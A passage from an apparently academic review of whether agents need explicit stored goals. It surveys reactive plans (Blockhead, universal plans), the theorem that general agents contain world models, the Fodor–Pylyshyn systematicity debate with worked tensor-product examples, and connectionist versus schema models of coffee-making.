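Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. The same counting argument would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

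Ginsberg had offered the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of lettered blocks, and ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ configurations. Its central circuit has only 152 gates. Like Pengi, it works through visual markers:

1. It finds any block, moves a marker down to the table, and jumps right from stack to stack until it reaches the last one, which is the model to copy.
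2. It reads the letter on the model's bottom block and finds another block with the same letter.
3. It moves any blocks on top of that block to the table, then puts the block in place on the new stack.
4. It moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process until that marker is over empty space.

Blockhead never records which blocks it has cleared away, because this doesn't affect what it does next. It needs only a few facts at a time, such as whether a marker is over a block, the table or empty space. The markers also give it a memory, so it can respond differently to the same image at different stages, which a system that only looks up its current sensor readings in a table cannot do.

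The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which performs much of the computation. Ginsberg had made a similar complaint about Nils Nilsson's solution to the fruitcake problem, which used special sensors to report how much of the word was complete. Chapman argues that Blockhead's visual operations, apart from reading letters, are general ones that people also seem to have. But his program got the results of these operations directly from the simulated blocks world instead of analysing an image.

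Blockhead also passes one version of the changed-goal test. If someone replaces the model stack, Blockhead builds a different tower with the same circuit. The model stack on the table specifies the goal, and Blockhead reads it one block at a time without storing it in memory. But Blockhead can't accept any goal other than copying a stack. Chapman concedes related limits in Pengi, which is specific to its game, does not improve with practice, and cannot respond to some kinds of new situations.

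*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as stores of ready-made responses, which use more memory to save time. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) reports that for *N* blocks the number of states is roughly *N*ᴺ, while the size of the universal plan grows only as *N*³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 multiplies the number of states by about 10¹⁶ but the size of the plan by about 8. The plan stays small because it uses variables that the robot fills in as it acts, so a single entry about "the block on top of *x*" covers every block that might be there.

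The people who live with a robot can supply structure too. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) list the conventions that agents maintain as one of the things that simplify activity. For instance, if everyone returns the sugar to the same shelf, the kitchen robot needs no reactions for finding the sugar elsewhere.

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) proves that a universal plan cannot be small, fast and complete for planning problems in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. "Small" and "fast" here mean that size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Completeness is easy if the plan can be large, like a huge table that responds quickly, or slow, like a small program that runs a planner at every step. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that specify an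 action for every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning. His objection is strongest against the first kind.

### What an agent with many goals must have learned

Compression can also work across goals. A rule for going to whatever destination the command names serves every destination with the same connections, but the system must then receive the goal as an input. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what such a system must have learned if it succeeds at many goals. They make these assumptions:

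- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules do not change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can observe the state fully.
- The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a function that takes the history so far and a goal and returns one action, with no randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Each subgoal must come true now, at the next step or eventually. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
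- For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

A world model here means an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, for every such transition. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out an estimate *P̂* from the policy alone, with an error of at most

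|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.35 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. The model can omit rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times *P*.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Imagine a kitchen drawer that sticks and opens on 35% of pulls, and an observer who does not know this figure. The observer gives the robot the following goal: either press the left button and then have the drawer open at most *k* times in 20 pulls, or press the right button and then have it open more than *k* times. The chance of the first alternative is

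Pr(at most *k*) = Σ C(20, *r*) *P*ʳ(1 − *P*)²⁰⁻ʳ, summed from *r* = 0 to *k*.

| *k* | At most *k* | More than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Right button |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Right button |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Left button |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Left button |

An ideal robot switches to the left button at *k* = 7, so the observer estimates *P* as 7/20 = 0.35. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each value of *k*. A less competent robot makes the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.3, it may press either button at *k* = 6, because a 0.42 chance is more than 70% of 0.58. The estimate could then be 0.30. Repeating the procedure for every transition gives the whole world model.

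Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the bound would suggest.

They also prove that the result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal for every goal that must be achieved at the next step, even if its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

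### World models and stored objectives

Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, since an agent that generalises across long tasks must learn how its world works. But the theorem has little bearing on Pengi or the robot that visits Stan, because their goals are fixed.

The theorem also does not show that an agent needs a stored goal. The policy receives its goal as an input by definition, and the probabilities the observer recovers do not involve any goal. The theorem does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan either, which researchers have investigated by looking inside trained game-playing networks. A huge table listing a good action for every history and every deep goal would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could calculate the probabilities from its entries. The table of 9.6 billion entries would not be enough, because its goals all have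 a depth of 1, and the bound is useless at that depth.

This sense of "contains" is broad. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided that δ is below ½. Without this limit, an agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin and always get at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that do not act at random.

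Cifuentes finds the extension to hidden states somewhat counterintuitive. The theorem covers an agent to which every state looks the same. After its first choice, such an agent can move at random until it succeeds, though it cannot tell when it has. The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and it may also fail if the agent has to be quick. Because general agents are not equally good at everything, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) groups goals whose best chance of success depends on only one transition. An agent's competence at those goals can then support a guarantee about that transition.

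### Inferring a goal that is not stored

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Each takes two of the three elements (goal, world model and policy) and derives the third.

| Given | Inferred | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| World model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and its goals | World model | The algorithm of Richens and colleagues |

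The second row shows how an observer can identify a compiled goal. Someone with a map of the building who sees Kaelbling's robot turn toward Stan's office and drive there from many starting points can infer that its goal is to be there. The inference can be correct even though the circuit contains only conditions and wheel speeds. Because the goal is tacit, identifying it does not give the observer an item in the circuit to delete or replace.

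The observer may also be unable to tell which of several goals fits the robot's behavior. If the only battery charger is in Stan's office, a robot built to recharge could make the same journeys as one built to visit Stan. Moving the charger to another room would distinguish them, since the robot built to visit Stan would still go to his office. Richens and colleagues cite a general result that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by knowing its best policy in several different environments.

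## Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and distributed representations of structured goals

A user can switch STRIPS from stacking A on B to stacking B on A by exchanging two names in its goal formula, whereas a GAPPS robot with a fixed goal needs a new circuit. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn built a general argument on contrasts of this kind. They wrote mainly about thoughts and sentences, and they argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network at the level where it represents things.

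### The argument of 1988

Classicists and connectionists agreed that minds contain states that represent the world, but disagreed about whether those states have parts. In a Classical system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn define it, complex symbols contain simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. The system's operations also depend on that arrangement.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two tiny machines. The Classical one has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P, whatever P and Q are. The network has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". Only the label "A and B" has parts, and the network would run the same way if someone changed all the labels.

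The argument has five steps:

1. Thought is productive: people can in principle think indefinitely many different thoughts.
2. Thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. Structured symbols explain both facts, because the same parts and the same rules of combination produce all these thoughts.
4. A network whose nodes have no parts does not explain them, since it could contain a node for one thought and none for the other.
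5. A network can acquire structured symbols by implementing a Classical machine, but it then describes the machine's hardware and offers no rival theory of thought.

The first step depends on an idealisation, because people can think only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading network researchers, had doubted this idealisation because people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people easily follow a long chain about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat, so the difficulty may come from limited memory. They then stop relying on productivity and base their argument on systematicity, which doesn't require assuming an infinite capacity for thought.

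Fodor and Pylyshyn support the second step by comparing learning a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals, and are "prepared to bet" that an animal able to learn to choose a picture with a square larger than a triangle could also learn the reverse. They present no experiment to show this, so the premise is much better supported for people than for animals.

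Inference should be systematic as well. A mind that can infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two people and from one about four should also be able to infer it from one about three. A network with a separate node for each sentence could lack this ability. An engineer could avoid such gaps by adding a node for "*b* is above *a*" whenever the network has one for "*a* is above *b*". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory must supply a mechanism that produces it.

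Spreading a representation over many units does not by itself give it meaningful parts, because a pattern can cover a thousand units without any part of it representing anything. Features such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved" are not enough either. Suppose someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The set of features might contain John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people affected, and the relations of loving and hating. The same set also fits the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but a network would need about as many of them as there are sentences.

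*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma: connectionism fails as a theory if it cannot explain systematicity, and fails as an alternative if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes much the same dilemma and disputes the argument behind it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject the assumption that connectionists do without structured representations, and point to many attempts to build them into networks.

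### From thoughts to goals

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss goals in a footnote to their 1988 paper. Smolensky had suggested that a river is not a cognitive system because it cannot satisfy many goals under many conditions. They reply that the number of goals depends on how one divides them up, since a river that "wants" to reach the sea also wants to get halfway there, and then half of the remaining distance. They say the real difference is that states representing goals help cause what people do but not what rivers do. In this report's terms, the river has at most a tacit goal.

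The systematicity argument can also be applied to goals, though Fodor and Pylyshyn do not do so. An agent that can want A on B can presumably also want B on A, even if it never does. This follows if its goal is a structure made of A, B and a relation, because the same parts in another order give the other goal. But if each goal is a separate unit or circuit, an agent could be capable of one goal but not the other.

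Extending the argument to goals requires an additional premise. A robot may be able to perceive both "A on B" and "B on A" but be wired to work only toward the first, in which case its perception is systematic but its goals are not. For its goals to be systematic, an agent must also be able to adopt as a goal any state of this kind that it can represent.

Even a fully Classical machine does not have to store its goals. Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that such a machine can have its whole program wired in, as long as the data it works on are explicit symbols. For example, the Soar program that builds a single tower manipulates structured descriptions of blocks, but its goal exists only in a rule. The 1988 argument therefore supports the view that if a system can take many goals, whatever specifies them should be structured, but it does not show that a system must store a goal to pursue it.

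### How tensor products keep track of order

The simplest way to represent several things at once in a network is to add their patterns. Let block A be the pattern (1, 0) and block B the pattern (0, 1). Then

A + B = (1, 1) = B + A,

so the network cannot tell "A on B" from "B on A".

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a way to keep the order, developed partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "A on B", A fills the role of top block and B fills the role of bottom block. Each filler and each role has a pattern of activity. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern, an operation written ⊗. It then adds the bindings together.

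Let top = (1, 1)/√2 and bottom = (1, −1)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives each pattern a length of 1. The two bindings for "A on B" are

A ⊗ top = [0.71, 0.71; 0, 0] and B ⊗ bottom = [0, 0; 0.71, −0.71],

where the semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Adding them gives the first line of the table, and exchanging the blocks gives the second. Each number is the activity of one unit.

| Goal | Calculation | First row | Second row |
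|---|---|---|---|
| A on B | A ⊗ top + B ⊗ bottom | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| B on A | B ⊗ top + A ⊗ bottom | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The matrices differ, so the network can distinguish the goals. To retrieve the block that goes on top, the network multiplies each row by the pattern for "top" and adds the products. For "A on B", the first row gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the pattern for A. Multiplying by "bottom" gives (0, 1), the pattern for B.

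No single entry stands for A. The top-left unit has the same activity in both goals, and only the first row as a whole shows whether A is the top or the bottom block. But A's contribution does lie entirely in that row, because the pattern (1, 0) uses just one unit. With A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, −0.8), both blocks contribute to every entry:

A on B = [0.99, 0.14; −0.14, 0.99],

B on A = [0.99, −0.14; −0.14, −0.99].

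Multiplying the first of these matrices by "top" still gives (0.8, 0.6), the new pattern for A.

Smolensky proves that a network can recover every filler exactly if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, the roles are also at right angles, so multiplying by a role's own pattern recovers its filler. At other angles, the result also contains some of the wrong filler. If both roles have length 1, the wrong filler is scaled by the cosine of the angle between the roles. At 60°, multiplying "A on B" by the pattern for the top role gives A + 0.5B. Multiplying by a different pattern can remove the error, but the network has to compute that pattern.

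Capacity is also limited, because two role units can hold only two independent roles and a third would interfere with them. Accuracy falls gradually as a structure outgrows the network instead of collapsing at a fixed size, a decline Smolensky describes as graceful.

The ambiguity that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in sets of features returns when a goal involves two towers. "A on B and C on D" and "A on D and C on B" both bind A and C to "top" and B and D to "bottom", so they have the same representation. Smolensky discusses the same confusion with pairs of letters and shows that it disappears if each role includes the neighbouring item. In the first goal, A would then fill the role "on B" and C the role "on D".

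The network does not need a separate unit for each of these roles, because it can build "on B" by multiplying a pattern for "on" by the pattern for B. If each block is a pattern over 10 units and each relation a pattern over 5, the product of a block, a relation and a second block needs 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 units, no matter how many different blocks the patterns represent. This avoids the explosion of features that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, though each further level of nesting multiplies the number of units again.

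The network can also use this arithmetic to edit the goal. To replace A with C as the top block, it adds (C − A) ⊗ top to the matrix, which leaves the bottom block unchanged. If the network's behaviour depends on the matrix, the goal is explicit in the sense used here, even though no unit is reserved for it.

### A working production system

*A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) describes a network that stores and applies if-then rules. *Symbols Among the Neurons*, also by Touretzky and Hinton, presented the network's predecessor as a partial answer to the criticism that networks are not powerful enough for symbolic reasoning. An early version allowed no variables in its rules, and Touretzky and Hinton call it "conceptually very close to a finite state machine". The 1988 system handles one variable per rule.

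Its working memory holds triples of symbols, such as (F A B). With 25 symbols there are 25³ = 15,625 possible triples, but the memory has only 2,000 units. Each unit has three randomly chosen lists of six symbols, one for each position, and responds to any triple whose symbols appear in the matching lists. It therefore responds to 6³ = 216 triples. The average number of units for a triple is

(216 / 15,625) × 2,000 ≈ 28.

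The system stores a triple by turning on all the units that represent it. After Touretzky and Hinton stored (F A B) and (F C D), 55 units were active. These included all the units for both stored triples, but at most about 40% of the units for any other triple.

The memory has no fixed number of slots, and its capacity depends on how similar the stored triples are. If they are random, it can hold about 20 before some absent triple has 75% of its units on. If they are very similar, storing five is enough to turn on 86% of an absent triple's units. Deleting a triple can also weaken related ones that are still stored, because they share units. In one test, deleting six triples very similar to a stored one left only 22% of the stored triple's units active.

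A typical rule reads:

(*x* A B) and (*x* C D) → add (G *x* P), delete (*x* R *x*).

The additions and deletions resemble those of a STRIPS operator. To apply the rule, the network must find two stored triples that fit and begin with the same symbol. Four groups of units search at the same time:

- Two clause groups copy from working memory, but units within each group inhibit one another so that only about 28 can stay on, enough for one triple.
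- A rule group gives each rule 40 units, which support one another and inhibit those of other rules.
- A binding group of 333 units votes on the value of *x*. Each unit votes for three symbols, so when the group settles, the winner has about 40 votes and the others three or four each.

The connections between groups work in both directions. If the binding group leans toward F, it strengthens triples beginning with F in both clause groups, and these strengthen the votes for F in return. The network settles when no unit can lower a quantity called the energy by switching on or off:

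*E* = Σ *θ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ.

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, *θ*ᵢ is its threshold, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*, with each pair counted once. Touretzky and Hinton argue that a correct match of rule, triples and variable has the lowest energy.

The network can still get stuck in a state that doesn't have the lowest energy. Take two units with thresholds of 1 and a weight of 3 between them. The energy is 0 with both off, 1 with one on, and −1 with both on. When both are off, switching on either one alone raises the energy, so the pair never reaches the lower-energy state. Adding randomness to the switching, as in a Boltzmann machine, can help the pair escape.

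Touretzky and Hinton do not apply the system to goals, but its format would allow it. If one symbol meant "should be on", a rule could add a command to move *x* onto B when *x* should be on B and *x* is clear. Each goal would be both explicit and distributed across about 28 units. To replace the goal "A should be on B" with "B should be on A", a user would turn off one set of units and turn on another, without changing the rules. The two sets would share only one unit on average.

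The system represents both goals equally well, but its rules are less systematic than its memory. The variable has to come first in both of a rule's conditions, so a programmer can write one rule about any block that should be on B but needs 25 separate rules to cover A being on any block. Touretzky and Hinton report that a later version let the variable appear in other positions but introduced a new kind of binding error.

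Touretzky and Hinton conclude that their system refutes any strong claim that distributed networks cannot process symbols. They concede that critics could still say they "merely implemented" a very simple production system inefficiently. Fodor and Pylyshyn would classify it as an implementation, as they did another of Touretzky's programs, BoltzCONS. BoltzCONS represents stacks and trees in a distributed memory. A network can therefore hold even a goal stack, but this doesn't show whether a network needs one.

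Smolensky agrees that implementation alone would achieve little. A network that only copied a symbolic program might run faster and tolerate damage better, but it would be as brittle as the program. He wants the network to process a structure through many weak constraints acting in parallel rather than by executing symbolic rules one after another. Touretzky and Hinton hoped for a similar benefit. Their network could in principle choose the best partial match when no rule fits exactly, but they had not yet demonstrated this.

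### Are the recovered parts causes?

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). They argued that a part of a Classical symbol is present whenever the whole symbol is. Nobody can write "A on B" without writing "A", and the written "A" can affect what a machine does next. When a tensor product for "A on B" is active, the pattern for A need not be active anywhere. A mathematician can compute that pattern from the tensor product, just as one can split the number 7 into 3 and 4, but only the units' actual activities cause anything. On this view, the pattern for A cannot explain the network's behaviour if it is not active.

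Smolensky accepted in later replies that the units, rather than the constituents, cause the network's behaviour. He argued that the constituents can still explain what the network computes, because the structure of its patterns and weights makes its input-output behaviour follow symbolic rules.

The example above shows what he had in mind. Suppose a network should turn any goal "*x* on *y*" into "*y* on *x*". With the roles chosen earlier, it can do this by keeping the first column of the matrix and reversing the sign of the second:

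[0.99, 0.14; −0.14, 0.99] → [0.99, −0.14; −0.14, −0.99].

Each of the four units either passes on its activity or reverses it, without ever extracting A or B. The operation works for any two blocks, including ones the network has never handled before, because reversing the second column turns "top" into "bottom" and "bottom" into "top". A list of the four activities would be enough to predict each result, but it would not explain why the operation always exchanges the blocks.

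David Chalmers showed in 1990 that a network could also learn such an operation. His network turned compressed codes of active sentences into codes of passive ones without unpacking the words first, and it succeeded with sentences it had not been trained to transform.

If a cause must be a separate physical part, Fodor and McLaughlin are right that the constituents are not causes. The definition of an explicit goal uses a weaker requirement, that changing A's contribution while leaving B's alone changes the outcome in the corresponding way. The constituents are causes in this weaker sense.

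Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a network using tensor products can be systematic but doesn't have to be. Nothing guarantees that a network able to represent "A on B" can also represent "B on A". They wanted systematicity to follow necessarily from the architecture.

Classical architecture may not meet this demand either. A programmer can write a STRIPS operator that only moves A onto B and omit its counterpart, which leaves a Classical program that cannot stack B on A. Kenneth Aizawa developed a similar objection at length in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003), concluding that both sides need extra assumptions to explain why thought is systematic. Structured symbols make systematic goals easy to provide, but a programmer or some other process must still supply the rules that use them.

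### Many goals in one set of weights

A network can represent its current goal as a pattern of activity, but it stores its long-term knowledge in its weights, and each weight may contribute to all of that knowledge. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a radical conclusion from this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990).

In everyday explanations, one belief or desire can cause an act while another that would have favoured the same act plays no part. A woman may want to send email and to speak to her assistant, and she can do both at her office. If she goes there, it makes sense to ask which desire caused her to go. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that this question has no answer in many networks, because no separate state corresponds to each belief or desire.

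Their example was a small network that had learned to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Every judgement used the same small set of connections, so no group of weights stored only the information about dogs. When they trained a similar network on the same 16 statements plus one more, its weights differed throughout. They concluded that if the mind works like this, beliefs and desires as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

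Several philosophers answered that Ramsey and colleagues had looked at the wrong level of analysis. Andy Clark pointed out that researchers can group a network's hidden activity patterns and find that similar statements produce similar patterns, even when inspecting the individual weights reveals nothing. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel gave a counterexample in 1994 in which the same connections encode several representations, but not all are causally active.

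The second pair of matrices above can show how this is possible. Read [0.99, 0.14; −0.14, 0.99] as the weights of a network with two inputs and two outputs. Let "top" now stand for the cue "the guest is thirsty" and "bottom" for "the guest is hungry". Let A be the goal of making tea and B that of heating soup. All four weights take part in both associations. Subtracting A ⊗ top removes the first:

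| Weights | Response to "thirsty" | Response to "hungry" |
|---|---|---|
| [0.99, 0.14; −0.14, 0.99] | (0.8, 0.6), make tea | (0.6, −0.8), heat soup |
| [0.42, −0.42; −0.57, 0.57] | (0, 0), no goal | (0.6, −0.8), heat soup |

Changing every weight has altered only one response. If the guest is thirsty and not hungry, one can say that the association with tea caused the robot to make tea, even though the association with soup is stored in all the same weights. Associations that are stored together can therefore still be separate causes.

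One association can be removed here without disturbing the others because the network is linear and the cues are at right angles. In a trained network with hidden layers, removing one may disturb others, and an engineer has to find out by experiment how much. Ramsey and colleagues could also reply that a direction in weight space is too abstract to be a belief.

Their argument applies less to a goal that the system receives as input or holds in its activity while it works. In the production system, a user can delete "A should be on B" without changing any weights. A lasting goal that training has spread through the weights is harder to isolate. If the network learned only reactions, such as sweetening tea, it may contain no separate goal to isolate.

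### Tests of systematicity since 2018

Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted gaps in what networks can do. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this prediction in 2018 with SCAN, a set of artificial commands in which "jump twice", for example, means two jumps. Because the commands specify what to do, the experiment also tests whether a network can carry out new combinations of known subtasks.

When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, their best network carried out 99.8% of the remaining commands correctly. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on the other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "look and run". On new commands that combined "jump" with familiar words, the highest accuracy was about 1%. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean has no trouble with "jump twice".

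In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni kept a standard architecture, the transformer, and changed how it was trained. Each training episode used a new miniature language. The network saw a few instructions with their correct outputs and had to answer new instructions in the same language. Because word meanings changed between episodes, memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn to combine whatever meanings the examples supplied.

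They compared the network with 25 people who learned made-up words for coloured circles and for operations such as repeating a sequence. After 14 examples, people gave the systematic answer to new instructions about 81% of the time, and the network did so about 82% of the time. The network also made some of the same kinds of errors as people. On SCAN and a similar test based on English sentences, a version of the network had an error rate below 1% when it had to use familiar words in new combinations.

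The same approach failed completely when the test required longer outputs than any in training, or sentences with new and more complex structures. The network had learned to put new words into familiar patterns but not to extend those patterns. People, by contrast, sometimes generalise to longer sequences, and a symbolic rule for "twice" works at any length.

These results partly meet the demand for a mechanism. Practicing recombination made the network systematic within the range of what it practiced. The architecture did not guarantee this, since the same kind of network has gaps in its systematicity after ordinary training. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this explains why one trained network is systematic, but not why all human minds are. Lake and Baroni's approach would explain systematicity in all human minds only if childhood or evolution supplies comparable practice.

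*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), a position paper, disputes that the 2023 network met the challenge. It argues that such systems succeed, if at all, only when the training problem is defined narrowly, and concludes that no neural network has yet learned human-like systematicity.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports more favourable results from experiments on families of tasks built from shared components. Standard networks learned to handle new combinations when the researchers increased the amount of data and the network's size, provided the training tasks covered the range of possible combinations well enough. When networks generalised in this way, the researchers could also use a simple linear calculation to recover the components of the current task from the networks' hidden activity.

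Multiplying a tensor product by a role pattern is a calculation of the same kind. The finding suggests that networks able to recombine tasks may develop separable representations of a task's parts without anyone designing those representations. It is still only a correlation, because the network may not use the components that an observer can recover.

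## Coffee-making models with and without goal units

Psychologists have built two rival models of making a cup of instant coffee, one with separate nodes for goals and one without. Their exchange is the most direct published dispute over whether goals must be explicit. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published the model with goal nodes in 2000. In 2004, Botvinick and Plaut responded in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* with a simple recurrent network, a neural network whose hidden units receive their own previous state as input. Both models cover routine action, which is behavior so familiar that people carry out its steps with little attention.

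Both models also have to solve a problem the psychologist Karl Lashley raised in 1951. If each action triggered the next, an action that occurs in several places could not determine what should follow it. In one of Botvinick and Plaut's coffee sequences, the coffee maker looks four times at a cup of brown liquid while holding an empty spoon before the cream goes in.

| Step | What has just happened | Correct action |
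|---|---|---|
| 10 | Coffee has gone into the water | Stir |
| 11 | The coffee maker has stirred it | Look for the sugar |
| 21 | Sugar has gone in | Stir |
| 22 | The coffee maker has stirred it | Look for the cream |

Sugar in the cup is invisible in this task, so the four situations look identical. Choosing correctly requires some record of what has happened and which task is under way.

### Cooper and Shallice's schemas and goals

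A schema is a stored routine for a familiar task, such as adding sugar from a packet. The 2000 model uses a localist representation, in which each schema has its own node in a network. The nodes form a hierarchy in which schemas alternate with goals. The schema for making coffee leads to goals such as sweetening the drink, each goal leads to one or more schemas that can achieve it, and the lowest schemas are simple actions such as picking something up.

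Suppose the coffee schema is active and the sugar packet is in view, but the sugar bowl is in a cupboard. The model works roughly as follows:

1. The coffee schema sends activation toward the schemas that can achieve its goals.
2. The goal of sweetening the drink passes this activation to "sugar from packet" and "sugar from bowl".
3. The visible packet adds activation to the first of these. The two schemas inhibit each other, so the stronger one suppresses its rival.
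4. When "sugar from packet" reaches a threshold, the model selects it, and activation flows down to its own steps.
5. Once the drink has sugar, the goal no longer supports either schema, and the model turns to what remains.

The goals in this model are explicit, since each is a separate item that affects which actions the model selects. The goals of adding sugar and adding cream can both be active, and which is pursued first depends on which schema becomes strongest and which preconditions hold, so the goals do not form a goal stack.

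Cooper and Shallice also used the model to simulate errors. Weakening the flow of activation from higher to lower schemas produced omissions, while weakening the inhibition between competing schemas produced repetitions.

### Objections to the hierarchy

Botvinick and Plaut accept that everyday tasks have a roughly hierarchical structure, but they object to models that copy this structure into the architecture. In most such models, including the one from 2000, the programmer builds the hierarchy. Models that learn a hierarchy must identify where each subtask begins and ends before they can assign a node to it. But people often work out these boundaries from their knowledge of the sequence, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

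A second objection concerns the rules that keep the actions in order. In the 2000 model, activation reaches a schema only after the appropriate earlier steps are complete, and higher schemas stay active until all their subgoals are achieved. Botvinick and Plaut point out that Cooper and Shallice stipulate both rules without providing a mechanism that monitors the goals. An important part of the ability the model is meant to explain is therefore built into it.

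They illustrate a third difficulty with a waiter who makes coffee for three regular customers. One takes no sugar, one takes one spoonful and one takes two. If the waiter has a single schema for adding sugar, that schema does not specify the right amount for each customer. If he has several, the model does not capture how much the schemas have in common. The same choice arises for the coffee schema as a whole.

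A programmer could give the schema a slot for the number of spoonfuls, as some theories of schemas do. Botvinick and Plaut reply that slots require a sharp boundary between tasks that share a schema and tasks that do not. Spreading peanut butter and spreading jelly could plausibly share a schema, but it is less clear whether that schema should also cover icing a cake or waxing a car.

### How the recurrent network makes coffee

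Botvinick and Plaut's network has 39 input units, 50 hidden units and 19 output units. Eighteen inputs describe the object the simulated agent is looking at, with features such as "cup", "torn" and "brown liquid". Another nineteen describe what is in the agent's hand, including one unit for an empty hand. The last two are instruction units, one for coffee and one for tea.

Twelve of the network's output units stand for actions such as "pick up", "pour" and "stir", and seven direct its gaze, for example to the spoon. An action applies to whatever the network is looking at, using whatever it is holding. Pengi, the game-playing program described earlier, also picked out objects by their current role in the activity, and Botvinick and Plaut cite it as a precedent.

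If *x*(*t*) is the input at step *t*, *h*(*t*) the hidden pattern and *a*(*t*) the output, the network computes

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*Wx*(*t*) + *Uh*(*t* − 1)),

*a*(*t*) = *f*(*Vh*(*t*)),

where *W*, *U* and *V* are tables of weights and *f* is the logistic function. (The biases are left out here.) The term *Uh*(*t* − 1) lets earlier events affect the present choice, because the previous hidden pattern can carry traces of them.

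The training set contained four coffee sequences and two tea sequences:

- Coffee always began with adding the grounds and ended with drinking. In between came sugar and cream, in either order, with the sugar from either a packet or a bowl.
- Tea consisted of dipping the tea bag, adding sugar from a packet or a bowl, and drinking.

The version of the coffee task quoted above takes 37 steps, and tea with a sugar packet takes 20. Botvinick and Plaut also included 267 single-step examples, one for each physically possible situation, that listed every plausible action. These supplied general knowledge, such as that an empty hand cannot put anything down.

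The training procedure compared each output with the correct action and adjusted the weights at the end of each sequence. After every step it presented the next correct situation, whatever the network had chosen. Training ran for 20,000 passes through the set, though the network already chose correctly after about 10,000. In half of the coffee and tea examples, the relevant instruction unit was on for the first step only. After that, the network could retain information about the task only in the hidden pattern.

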